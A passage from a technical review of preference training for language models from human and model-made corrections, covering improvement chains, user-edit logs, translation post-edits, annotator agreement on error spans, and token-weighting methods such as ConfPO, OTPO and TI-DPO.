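The same Llama model then received the answer, the marks, the reasons and the source document. Its prompt asked it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and to write out the whole answer after each fix. If an annotator had marked "1968" and "as everyone knows" in the Apollo sentence, the chain would have three versions:

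1. "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968, as everyone knows, and Neil Armstrong commanded it."
2. "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, as everyone knows, and Neil Armstrong commanded it."
3. "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and Neil Armstrong commanded it."

This chain gives two preference pairs, one for each step. The prompt let the model change words around a span when coherence required it, and asked for edits of about the same length as the original text. The researchers used Levenshtein distance to detect chains that broke the rules, for example by making several edits in one step, and regenerated them. They ended up with 277 chains and 1,303 pairs.

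The timings support the view that annotators spend most of their time reading. Choosing alone took an average of 419 seconds per pair of answers, and the full protocol took 455 seconds, 9% more. Both averages exclude unusually long or short times to reduce the effect of breaks. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators who choose carefully already work out their reasons, so recording them adds little effort.

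The full protocol yields one pair from the choice and 4.7 from each of the two answers, or 10.4 pairs in total. It takes 44 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone.

The training losses in the study use each pair as a whole-response label and do not weight individual tokens. An edit only makes the difference between the two responses smaller and easier to locate. The annotators' highlights are too coarse to serve as token labels, because they cover about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, or roughly 80 words per span. Aligning neighbouring versions in a chain would give finer labels, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not test an edit-weighted loss on their pairs.

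### What the chains gained

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several kinds of pair and compared the resulting models using Elo scores fitted to head-to-head comparisons. A model that leads another by $d$ points is expected to win with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 test prompts, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts.

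The 95% intervals in the table are for each model's gap to the best model, as judged by people, and not for the scores themselves.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Interval for the gap to the best model | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on the final versions | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs (two answers, one chosen) | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
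| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final version (full rewrite) | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, downsampled | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) | 1629 |

The model trained on all stepwise pairs leads the one trained on ordinary pairs by 169 points, so it should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The interval for that lead only just excludes zero, but with GPT-4 as the judge the lead was larger, at 253 points, and its interval was well away from zero. This is fairly good evidence that the marks improved the training data, at least for this model and this kind of question.

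The evidence for using every step of the chain is much weaker. Full rewrites scored 22 points below all the stepwise pairs, which corresponds to winning 47% of comparisons. With equal numbers of pairs, the stepwise pairs scored 8 points above the full rewrites with human judges but 15 points below them with the GPT-4 judge. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the model's original answer with a better version of it, regardless of how many steps separate the two.

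### Why counting pairs misleads

CH-Wang and colleagues warn against judging the data by the number of pairs. Pairs from one chain share a prompt, most of their text and often the same kinds of errors, so the model learns less from each additional pair than it would from a pair with a new prompt. The results support this, since training on 4.7 times as many stepwise pairs raised the human-judged score by only 14 points. The tenfold yield per annotation session is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learns from that session.

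Marking took 9% more annotation time than labelling ordinary pairs, and it raised the score from 1465 to 1634. In the footnote that contains this warning, the researchers instead report an improvement from 1612 to 1634, which makes the gain from marking look much smaller. But 1612 is the score of the full-rewrite model, which also needs the marks and so takes just as long to annotate.

The two kinds of pairs were also used to train different starting models. The researchers trained on the edited pairs after supervised fine-tuning on the final versions, but trained on the ordinary pairs directly from the base model, because choosing between responses produces no final versions. The supervised step did not improve the model by itself (1377 against 1383), so it probably explains little of the gap, though it could still have made the later preference training more effective.

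The training losses also differed, because the researchers tried DPO, DPO-Positive and two forms of anchored preference optimization (APO) on each kind of data and kept the one that worked best on validation data. This was DPO for ordinary pairs and APO-down for every kind of edited pair. DPO could degenerate catastrophically on stepwise pairs, as expected from the analysis of nearly identical responses. A developer who collected marks and then trained with standard DPO might therefore get none of the gain.

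CH-Wang and colleagues also doubt that every step in a chain improves the answer. An intermediate version may combine a repaired passage with an unrepaired one in a different style, and read worse than the version before it. They had no measure of how much each step improved the answer.

They suggest making the protocol cheaper by having annotators read one answer instead of two, mark only the one or two worst spans, or skip the reasons. They take the downsampled result as a sign that one mark per answer may be enough, but the downsampled pairs came from chains in which annotators had marked an average of 4.7 faults per answer. The closest test of a single mark is training on the original and the first edit, which scored 1525, about 95 points below the downsampled pairs. The first edit always repaired the first fault in the text, though, and marking only the worst fault might work better.

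### Whether the model can make the repair

This division of work saves money only if the model repairs the marked errors correctly. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) describes a pilot study of the same approach in translation. The language model tended to treat its own translations as correct and did not fix errors when simply told to. When the prompt included human error marks, the model edited the marked words twice as often, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of the edits correct.

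Marks therefore provide information that a model does not find by itself, but about three in ten edits in that study were still wrong. Using those edits as token-level labels would encourage mistakes. A failed repair in the improvement chains would likewise produce a pair whose chosen response is no better than the rejected one.

A person can also describe the fault in words. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators who, for each of several thousand Reddit posts, chose between two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary of their own. Data collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000, which is not broken down by task.

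A model then used the comment to rewrite the third summary in five ways, and a language model picked the best version. Fine-tuning on these rewrites worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. So in this task, a comment on one fault could replace a complete human rewrite.

In 2023, using models to make corrections depended on very large models. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter versions produced exactly the right sentence 36% to 39% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter versions at most 8%. By 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues could use an 8-billion-parameter model to repair long answers, although they did not report how many of its repairs succeeded.

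### Machine-made edits

Edits by a language model are much cheaper than human corrections. Guo and colleagues paid $21.45 in API fees, at 2023 prices, for ChatGPT to produce the 17,333 revisions in FIGA's dataset, or about a tenth of a cent each. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 for each answer that a person marked and corrected. At that rate, 17,333 human corrections would have cost about $28,600.

The API bill doesn't include the cost of the reference answers that guided the edits. Other people had already paid for the human preferences or the strong models behind them. A developer who had to commission 17,333 answers, at 15 minutes each and Wu and colleagues' average pay of $16.50 an hour, would spend about $71,500 before making any edits. The actual cost would be higher, because Guo and colleagues discarded every item that failed their reward filter.

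The more expensive references did not lead to better training data in FIGA's experiments. Guo and colleagues trained one model on 3,971 items from human-preference datasets and another on the same number from ordinary instruction datasets. The first averaged 30.5 on their benchmarks and the second 32.8, compared with 31.7 for the starting model. About half of the gap between the two comes from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that varied most in their other tests, and the two training sets also differ in subject matter. The comparison therefore shows only that human preferences were not necessary here, not that they are useless as a guide.

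Tasks without reference answers need another check, such as the clinical expert's review of Lai and colleagues' therapy dialogues. In specialised fields, such a review is likely to cost far more than the API fees.

### Edits that users make anyway

People who use a writing or coding assistant often correct its output because they need the result. The doctors' corrections used in SALT were of this kind. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study this situation in general in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They assume a log in which each entry contains a context $x$, the assistant's response $y$ and the user's edited version $y'$. After training on the log, the assistant answers new requests, and the cost $c$ of each response is its edit distance from the user's final version.

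Each entry can provide a training signal in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning treats $y'$ as a good response to imitate. DPO treats $y'$ and $y$ as a preference pair. Reinforcement learning uses the edit distance as a penalty on $y$.

Using DPO requires an argument, because the usual theory assumes that both responses come independently from the model. Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits satisfy

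$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

Here $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user edits $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal model, which best balances low edit cost with small drift from the reference model. Users therefore turn a worse response into a better one more often than the reverse.

A log entry that contains both $y$ and $y'$ can arise in two ways, depending on which one the assistant wrote. The odds that the user produced $y'$ and not $y$ are

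$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\pi_\star(y\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The last step uses the closed form of the ideal model, $\pi_\star\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(-c/\beta)$, where $c(x,y)$ is the expected edit cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The resulting odds are those of a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is the negative edit cost, so DPO is a valid way to learn from the log.

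The ideal model gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model could write, so if users sometimes delete "as everyone knows", the equation requires users who see the shorter sentence to sometimes add the phrase. Few people would do that, although the required rate can be very low if the ideal model gives the shorter sentence a much higher probability.

The analysis predicts when each signal works best. Suppose a user's edit produces the ideal response with probability at least $\gamma$. One round of editing then removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance between the assistant's responses and the ideal ones. Supervised fine-tuning can learn only what the edited responses contain, so with $\gamma=0.3$, up to 70% of the distance could remain no matter how many edits the log contains.

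DPO has no such limit, but it needs more data when the logged pairs cover few of the responses the trained model might write. Learning from edit distance is most efficient when that distance is a simple function of the response and the reference model already gives ideal responses a fair probability.

### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on writing summaries and emails. They left out the reinforcement learning variant because it was hard to implement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the assistant, and Qwen3-32B simulated the users. Each user had hidden preferences, such as a question-and-answer format or a professional greeting, which varied with the type of source text. A "strong" user edited to satisfy all the preferences at once, while a "weak" user made smaller edits to satisfy a few of them each time.

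The table gives the average edit distance on 200 new requests, divided by the length of the assistant's response. Lower is better, and the figure can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text. The column headings show who made the training edits. The user at test time was always strong.

| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
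| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus a supervised term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned much less about summaries from the weak user's edits than from the strong user's, as the theory predicts. Small edits require less effort from users, but they bring a response only part of the way to what the user wants.

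DPO did worse than no training on summaries with a strong user. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repeated text before scoring. Lai and colleagues saw the same problem in therapy dialogue. Adding a supervised term on the edited response reduced the edit distance on summaries from 1.08 to 0.21, but it did worse than DPO alone on emails with a weak user.

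The last row uses a bandit algorithm, which tries each trained model on live requests and increasingly picks the one whose responses need the fewest edits. It was close to the best method in every column but was never the best. The results were similar when a different language model, Llama-3.3-70B, simulated the user at test time.

These users were language models with fixed preferences, and no experiment involved people. Misra and colleagues argue that real users have a reason to edit well because they need the result, whereas paid annotators need quality checks. But people in a hurry may accept a flawed response without changing it. An unedited response gives DPO no signal, since the two sides of the pair are identical and their gradients cancel. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate that response, whether the user approved of it or did not read it closely.

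The researchers also reduced each edit to a pair of whole responses or a single distance. Aligning $y$ with $y'$ would produce token-level labels from the same log without further annotation, but they did not test a loss that uses these labels.

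## Are labels from corrections less noisy?

Corrections are probably more reliable than choices for telling which version is better, but much less reliable for telling which tokens were at fault.

### Wrong winners, harmless tokens and missed faults

An annotator who chooses between two responses can pick the worse one, and training then pushes every token in the pair in the wrong direction. Even when the choice is correct, the label applies to the whole rejected response, most of which may be fine.

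An editor may also make a change that doesn't improve the text. A useful change may replace harmless words near the fault, and those words then get a discourage label. The editor may miss a fault, which leaves it among the kept tokens.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, four of them wrong, and an editor changes those four plus eight that didn't need changing. In a second case, the editor changes the same eight but misses two of the wrong tokens.

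| Label | Tokens marked | Marked tokens at fault | Share that deserve the mark | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response rejected | 100 | 4 | 4% | 4 of 4 |
| Edit that catches every fault | 12 | 4 | 33% | 4 of 4 |
| Edit that misses two faults | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 of 4 |

The whole-response label penalizes 24 harmless tokens for each fault it penalizes. The complete edit reduces that to two, and the edit that misses two faults reduces it to four. Even a careless edit therefore marks faults far more precisely than a whole-response label, but it can miss some. FIGA ignores a missed fault, as it does all kept tokens, whereas SALT and LPO's supervised term reinforce it.

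More data can make up for random labeling mistakes. If annotators pick the wrong winner at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the average training signal against a fault that recurs across the dataset shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its size. With a quarter of the choices wrong, half the signal remains, and it still has the right sign. More data does not correct an editor who always replaces plain words with formal ones, because every new pair repeats that bias, and edit weights strengthen it.

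### Preferences by construction

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that corrections avoid wrong winners by design. In ordinary preference data, an annotator has to choose the better of two existing texts. This is hard in translation, where one version may be more fluent and the other more faithful or better in its terminology. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, in which people agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating single translations on a five-point scale. A post-editor, who corrects machine translations before publication, starts with one text and writes the second to improve it, so the preference exists before the better text does.

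The experiments used two public collections of machine translations with human corrections. The English–German set had 7,000 training examples from Wikipedia, and the English–Russian set had 9,290 from Microsoft's software documentation. The model was Tower-Base, a multilingual language model without instruction training.

Because they treat the preferences as certain, they replaced DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios, whereas IPO trains the gap towards a fixed size:

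$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Bigl(R(y_w)-R(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the target gap is 5. A variant, dCPO, adds a supervised term on the corrected translation. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural model that estimates translation quality, run without reference translations. Higher is better.

| Translations | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
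| Machine translations in the dataset | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human corrections of them | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO only | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO only | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by dCPO beat supervised fine-tuning alone by 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian, and both gains were statistically significant. It also cut the error score on MetricX, a separate automatic metric, by about 13% in both languages. IPO alone failed in Russian because Tower-Base often translated the instruction instead of the source text, and the IPO loss does not directly train a model to translate.

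The uncorrected machine translations were also useful. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections made the uncorrected translations more probable too, because the two texts are so similar. In Russian, it raised the log-probability of the uncorrected translations more, so the average gap per token between the two on the test set shrank from 0.161 to 0.133. Preference training widened the gap to as much as 0.419.

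These results show that post-edits work as preference pairs, but not that they are less noisy than choices, because Berger and colleagues did not train a model on ranked translations for comparison. They also had no human judges and used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training. The closest direct comparison is by CH-Wang and colleagues, who got a better model from pairs made from marked faults than from pairs made from choices.

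The trained models still did not reliably favour the corrections. After supervised fine-tuning and IPO, the German model gave the higher average log-probability to the correction in 67.5% of its training pairs, up from 55.1% before training. Some of the remaining pairs may contain edits that follow no pattern a model could learn, but training also stopped early, so it is unclear how much either factor contributed.

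### Is an edit always an improvement?

By construction, a correction guarantees only that the editor preferred the new text. Other readers may disagree, and the editor may make a mistake. *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark made partly from corrected machine translations, includes a small check of both risks. Annotators re-examined 30 translations that a native speaker had selected for correction, and judged that 16 were already accurate before correction. They found that the corrections nearly always improved the text, but one left it virtually equivalent and another made it worse because the editor had accidentally repeated a word.

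*skLEP* thus suggests that human edits rarely do harm but are often unnecessary. Kreutzer and colleagues had also seen participants edit translations that were already accurate and fluent. An unnecessary edit does little damage to a whole-response label, because the two versions are about equally good and the model learns little that is wrong. With token labels, the same edit wrongly marks specific words as errors.

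The argument doesn't cover texts that the editor leaves unchanged, because they contain no preference, just like unedited responses in a log of user edits. In Berger and colleagues' data, 6.4% of the German training examples and 56.7% of the Russian ones had no edits.

### Agreement on choices

Researchers often estimate noise by having several people label the same item. In the study of improvement chains, CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators label the same 100 items. For the choice between two answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

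With two equally popular options, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agree about 73% of the time. If one answer were really better in every pair, and each annotator independently picked the worse one at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%. By the formula above, the average push would be 69% of its full strength. But some pairs have no better answer, so part of the disagreement is a difference in taste.

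Annotators' agreement was negligible on the exact spans they marked and the reasons they gave. CH-Wang and colleagues do not treat this as active disagreement. They had not asked annotators to mark every good and bad passage, so a person could leave out a span and still accept it as reasonable when someone else marked it. They regard the variation as information about the range of human preferences. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by showing annotators each other's marks.

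### Agreement on spans

Machine translation researchers have run a test close to the missing one. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard method of human evaluation, professional translators mark each error span in a translation and give it a category and a severity. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two translators' marks overlap on news texts, using character-level F1, which is 1 for identical marks and gives half credit if the severity differs. Independent marks by two translators scored between 0.31 and 0.35.

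They then gave translators documents that already contained marks, without revealing who had made them. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The table gives each action as a percentage of the existing marks, first for Chinese–English and then for English–German.

| Existing marks made by | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same translator | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
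| another translator | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| an automatic system | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

Translators who had overlapped so little when working separately deleted only about a quarter of a colleague's marks, and they added new ones equal to more than half the original number. Most of the mismatch came from marks that one person had left out and another accepted, which supports CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation. Even when rereading their own work, translators added 30% to 41% more marks.

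Translators accepted some error marks uncritically. When Riley and colleagues planted false marks on randomly chosen words, translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. A few translators were responsible for most of these, including one who kept 79%. Even so, missed faults seem to be a bigger problem than false marks when professionals look for errors. Missed faults weaken the case for encouraging every kept token, at least in text that one person has checked once.

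The automatic systems were prompted GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro, both much weaker than 2026 models. Translators deleted about as many of the systems' marks as of a colleague's. The systems' main weakness was again that they missed errors, as human annotators had found 2.7 times as many.

An editor may change words that an evaluator would not mark as errors. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the edits of six professionals who had corrected the same English–Italian and English–Dutch translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. On average, the words one editor changed matched those changed by the other five with an F1 of 0.41. Random scores with the most favourable cut-off reached 0.27.

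Editors changed about 17% of the words in these texts. If two editors each change 17 words out of 100 and reach an F1 of 0.41, they change about seven of the same words, compared with about three if they chose at random. A token label from one editor therefore depends heavily on the editor. Sarti and colleagues found that even the ranking of automatic error detectors could change with the annotator, and recommended using several sets of labels.

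Annotators do not always agree more on overall judgements than on error spans. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), agreement across four translation directions ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 on error spans, by Krippendorff's alpha, and from 0.26 to 0.54 on whole segments, by Cohen's kappa. The two statistics correct for chance differently. The researchers credit their two-round annotation process for the favourable figures. Simpler instructions can also help. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked errors and their severity without choosing a category, then scored the whole translation. Agreement was higher than with MQM, and the work took 32% less time. Scores computed from the spans alone were worse than scores that also used the annotator's overall rating, which suggests that span marks and whole-response judgements carry partly different information.

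### Combining several editors

One way to remove idiosyncratic labels is to keep only the spans that several editors changed. In *QE4PE*, another study of post-editing, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had three professionals correct each text. The researchers marked a span as a minor error if two of the three had changed it and as a major error if all three had. They used these spans as a best case for highlighting errors to other translators, but did not train a language model on them.

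The worked example shows how much this could help. Suppose each editor has a 70% chance of changing each of the four faulty tokens and a one-in-twelve chance of changing each of the 96 harmless tokens. The table gives the expected results if the editors decide independently.

| Rule for marking a token | Faults marked | Harmless tokens marked | Share that deserve the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One editor changed it | 2.8 | 8.0 | 26% |
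| At least two of three changed it | 3.1 | 1.9 | 62% |
| All three changed it | 1.4 | 0.1 | 96% |

The two-of-three rule finds slightly more faults than a single editor and marks fewer than a quarter as many harmless tokens. But it triples the annotation cost, and real editors' mistakes are not independent. Three people who follow the same style guide will make the same unnecessary changes, as will three runs of the same language model.

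### Needless changes by model editors

Most methods for token labels use a language model as the editor, and grammar correction gives the cleanest measure of the editor's errors. In Karpo and Chernodub's prompt comparison, GPT-5.4, one of the stronger models of early 2026, made 51.1% of the human corrections under the plain prompt, and 57.6% of its edits matched human corrections. Under the strict prompt, which demanded minimal edits, it made 30.7% of the human corrections, and 70.2% of its edits matched.

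For a text in which people made 100 corrections, the plain prompt produces about 89 edits, of which 38 match no human correction. The strict prompt produces about 44, of which 13 match none. The strict prompt therefore removes two thirds of the unmatched edits, but it misses 69 of the human corrections, compared with 49 for the plain prompt. Some of the unmatched edits will be valid repairs that the human annotators overlooked, since Staruch and colleagues found such omissions in human-corrected text.

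The bias is larger when the model can rewrite for style. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) asked six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to improve human translations from English into 54 languages and dialects. The models changed 87% to 99% of the drafts, whereas human post-editors had changed 52% or 43% of the same collection, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used. The prompts did not ask for minimal edits, which probably explains part of the difference.

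Human editors were slightly more likely to change translations that followed the English closely, while all six models were more likely to change freer, more idiomatic ones. The correlations are weak, 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.10 for the models. If the models' edits became training labels, words would tend to get discourage labels because a human translator had expressed something idiomatically, and more pairs from the same editor would not average this out.

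Many of these revisions also failed to improve the translation, at least by MetricX. On its scale from 0 to 25, where lower is better, the human drafts averaged 3.02. Only Gemma 4 31B improved on that, with 2.76 or 2.90 depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The other models' revisions scored between 3.05 and 5.73. The metric compared each text with the final human revision, which favours leaving drafts alone because about half of them already matched it. Even so, these models' edits did not reliably improve the text.

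Models do not always over-edit. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of human corrections to commercial machine translation, reports that even the models that edited most made fewer changes than the human linguists. The models were given 20 worked examples in the prompt, and the drafts came from a machine, so there may have been more to fix. Smaller models can edit too little or too much. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of English–Sinhala translation, a Gemma model left 71.5% of the text unchanged and had a success rate of 4.0% on the needed corrections. NLLB-600M, a small translation model, edited more but had a success rate of 2.5%, and more than half of its changes concerned punctuation.

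An expert can filter out bad edits. The specialist who reviewed GPT-4.1's pairs for Lai and colleagues rejected about 9% of them. Even if every rejected pair had the wrong preference label, that error rate would be lower than the 16% estimated above for choices between long answers, though the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

The 9% counts only pairs that failed as a whole, so pairs that passed could still contain needless changes. The test pairs give a rough measure of these changes because the specialist also revised them by hand. Their two sides are 49% alike, against 37% in the unrevised training pairs. If the two sets were similar before the revision, nearly a fifth of GPT-4.1's edit distance was unnecessary. The specialist may also have missed some bad pairs, since the translators in Riley and colleagues' study sometimes accepted planted errors when they were shown text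 that was already marked.

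## Can the important tokens be found without edits?

To some extent, the important tokens can be found without edits. DPO can learn which tokens matter from whole-response labels, and several methods improve on this by inferring token weights from the model's probabilities, hidden representations or gradients. These methods outperform plain DPO on ordinary preference pairs, which have no written corrections. However, they identify influential or informative tokens, which are not necessarily wrong.

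### How DPO spreads a judgement over tokens

DPO gives every token the same coefficient, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that, at the optimum, $\beta a_t$ combines a token's own reward with the change the token makes to expected future reward. Because of the second part, the token that decided the judgement on a whole response can receive credit or blame for it.

Suppose people's only preference is to mark a sentence down by 1 if it dates the Moon landing to 1968, and the penalty is applied at the final full stop. The reference model writes "1968" with probability 0.70 and "1969" with probability 0.30, nothing else in the sentence affects the year, and $\beta=1$. Because drift from the reference model is also penalized, expected future reward is an exponential average. Before the year, it is $\log(0.30+0.70e^{-1})\approx-0.58$. It falls to −1 after "1968" and rises to 0 after "1969".

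| Token | Own reward | Change in expected future reward | Log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1968" | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| "1969" | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| final full stop after "1968" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| every other token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "1968" falls from 0.70 to 0.46, while the full stop, where the penalty is applied, keeps its probability. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, in general, shifting a reward to an earlier token in this way changes neither the preferences between responses nor the best model, so DPO can represent any set of token rewards that fits the preferences.

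The proof concerns what DPO can represent. How close DPO comes to the true rewards depends on whether the training data contains enough pairs to distinguish between the possible explanations.

To test this in practice, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A correct summary of one post about a job interview said that the writer had been offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to 250k and the position to management, then computed $\beta a_t$ for every token of both versions. The altered statements stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The altered position stood out even though it came after the altered salary, so the model had not simply assigned low values to everything that followed an error.

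This evidence consists of a few coloured texts, and the researchers call it qualitative and ask for a larger study. They chose alterations that plainly contradict the post, and did not count how often correct tokens stand out as much. The model had already trained on a whole dataset of comparisons, so the examples do not show that DPO learned efficiently or that token-level labels would have added nothing.

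Log-ratios are also hard to use as labels. The average log-ratio over the tokens that the reference model might write next equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This average is negative wherever training has changed the model's predictions, so a token with a slightly negative log-ratio may still be sound.

### Low-confidence tokens

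*ConfPO* uses the model's own probabilities to decide which tokens enter the loss. It keeps a token if its probability is at or below the average for the response:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The researchers measured the gradient of each token's log-probability in a small sample of responses. The few tokens with very large gradients were mostly ones the model gave low probability. Computing a separate gradient for every token would be too slow, so the method uses low probability as a substitute, which requires no extra computation. Selected tokens make up about 40% of the text at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

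A large gradient shows only that an update on the token would change the model a lot. An experiment with SimPO gives better support. It compared training on all tokens, only the likely tokens, and only the unlikely tokens. All three runs learned to rank the training pairs. Training on only the likely tokens did not improve the answers, but training on only the unlikely tokens improved them more than training on all tokens.

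Adding the token selection to the DPO loss raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-7B and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-8B. Length control corrects for the judge model's preference for long answers. The DPO results came from models that other researchers had trained and released, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gain.

The rule can miss a wrong token that the model was confident about, as the Apollo pair shows. With the invented probabilities from the FIGA example, and assuming that the eleven kept tokens average 0.65 in both versions, the threshold is about 0.58 in the revision and 0.60 in the original. In the revision, the rule selects "on", "20" and "1969", exactly the tokens the reviser added, along with any unlikely kept tokens. In the original, it selects "in", "as" and "everyone" but skips "1968", which the model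 wrote with probability 0.70. FIGA's filter, by contrast, penalises "1968" because the model was confident about it. ConfPO recomputes its selection during training, so "1968" would enter the loss if its probability fell below the average, but something else would have to lower it first.

### Tokens that match across the two responses

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTPO, which emphasises the places where two responses agree, whereas edit labels emphasise the places where they differ. Two answers to the same question are both likely to contain the main point, even if they word it differently, while digressions tend to appear in only one.

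Optimal transport is a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here each token of the chosen response holds some weight, and moving it to a token of the rejected response costs the distance between their hidden representations. The method finds the cheapest plan $\Gamma$, in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$. The "unbalanced" version it uses lets some weight stay behind, for a penalty. The weight of a chosen token is then

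$$w_i=\tau\,\frac{\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}},\qquad \tau=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

and the rejected tokens get theirs from the columns of the same plan. A token with a close counterpart moves most of its weight and so counts for more. Both responses have the same total weight, which removes DPO's tendency to favour longer answers.

In the Apollo pair, OTPO would probably give "Neil Armstrong" a high weight and "as everyone knows" a low one, roughly the opposite of what TD-DPO does. The two years might also get high weights, because "1968" and "1969" are likely to have similar representations. Agreement between two answers is better evidence that a token matters when the answers were written independently than when one is a correction of the other, since a reviser also leaves harmless filler unchanged.

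Li and colleagues tested OTPO on pairs they built by sampling several answers from the model and taking the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with OTPO, against 48.1% with DPO. Its raw win rate was lower with OTPO, at 47.6% against 51.5%, because its answers were about 17% shorter. The other three combinations of model and dataset gained between 0.5 and 1.7 points. On 50 questions, two experts preferred the OTPO model's answer to the starting model's 62% and 64% of the time, and the DPO model's 46% and 50% of the time.

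### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates how much each input token influences a model's output. TI-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, uses it to weight the tokens of both responses. The method takes the highest logit at the last position, which belongs to the token the model thinks most likely to come next. It then computes the gradient of that logit with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The size of the gradient, $I_t$, goes into the weight together with a bell curve over positions:

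$$w_t=\lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_k I_k}+(1-\lambda)\,P_t,\qquad P_t\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac12\Bigl(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\Bigr)^2\right)$$

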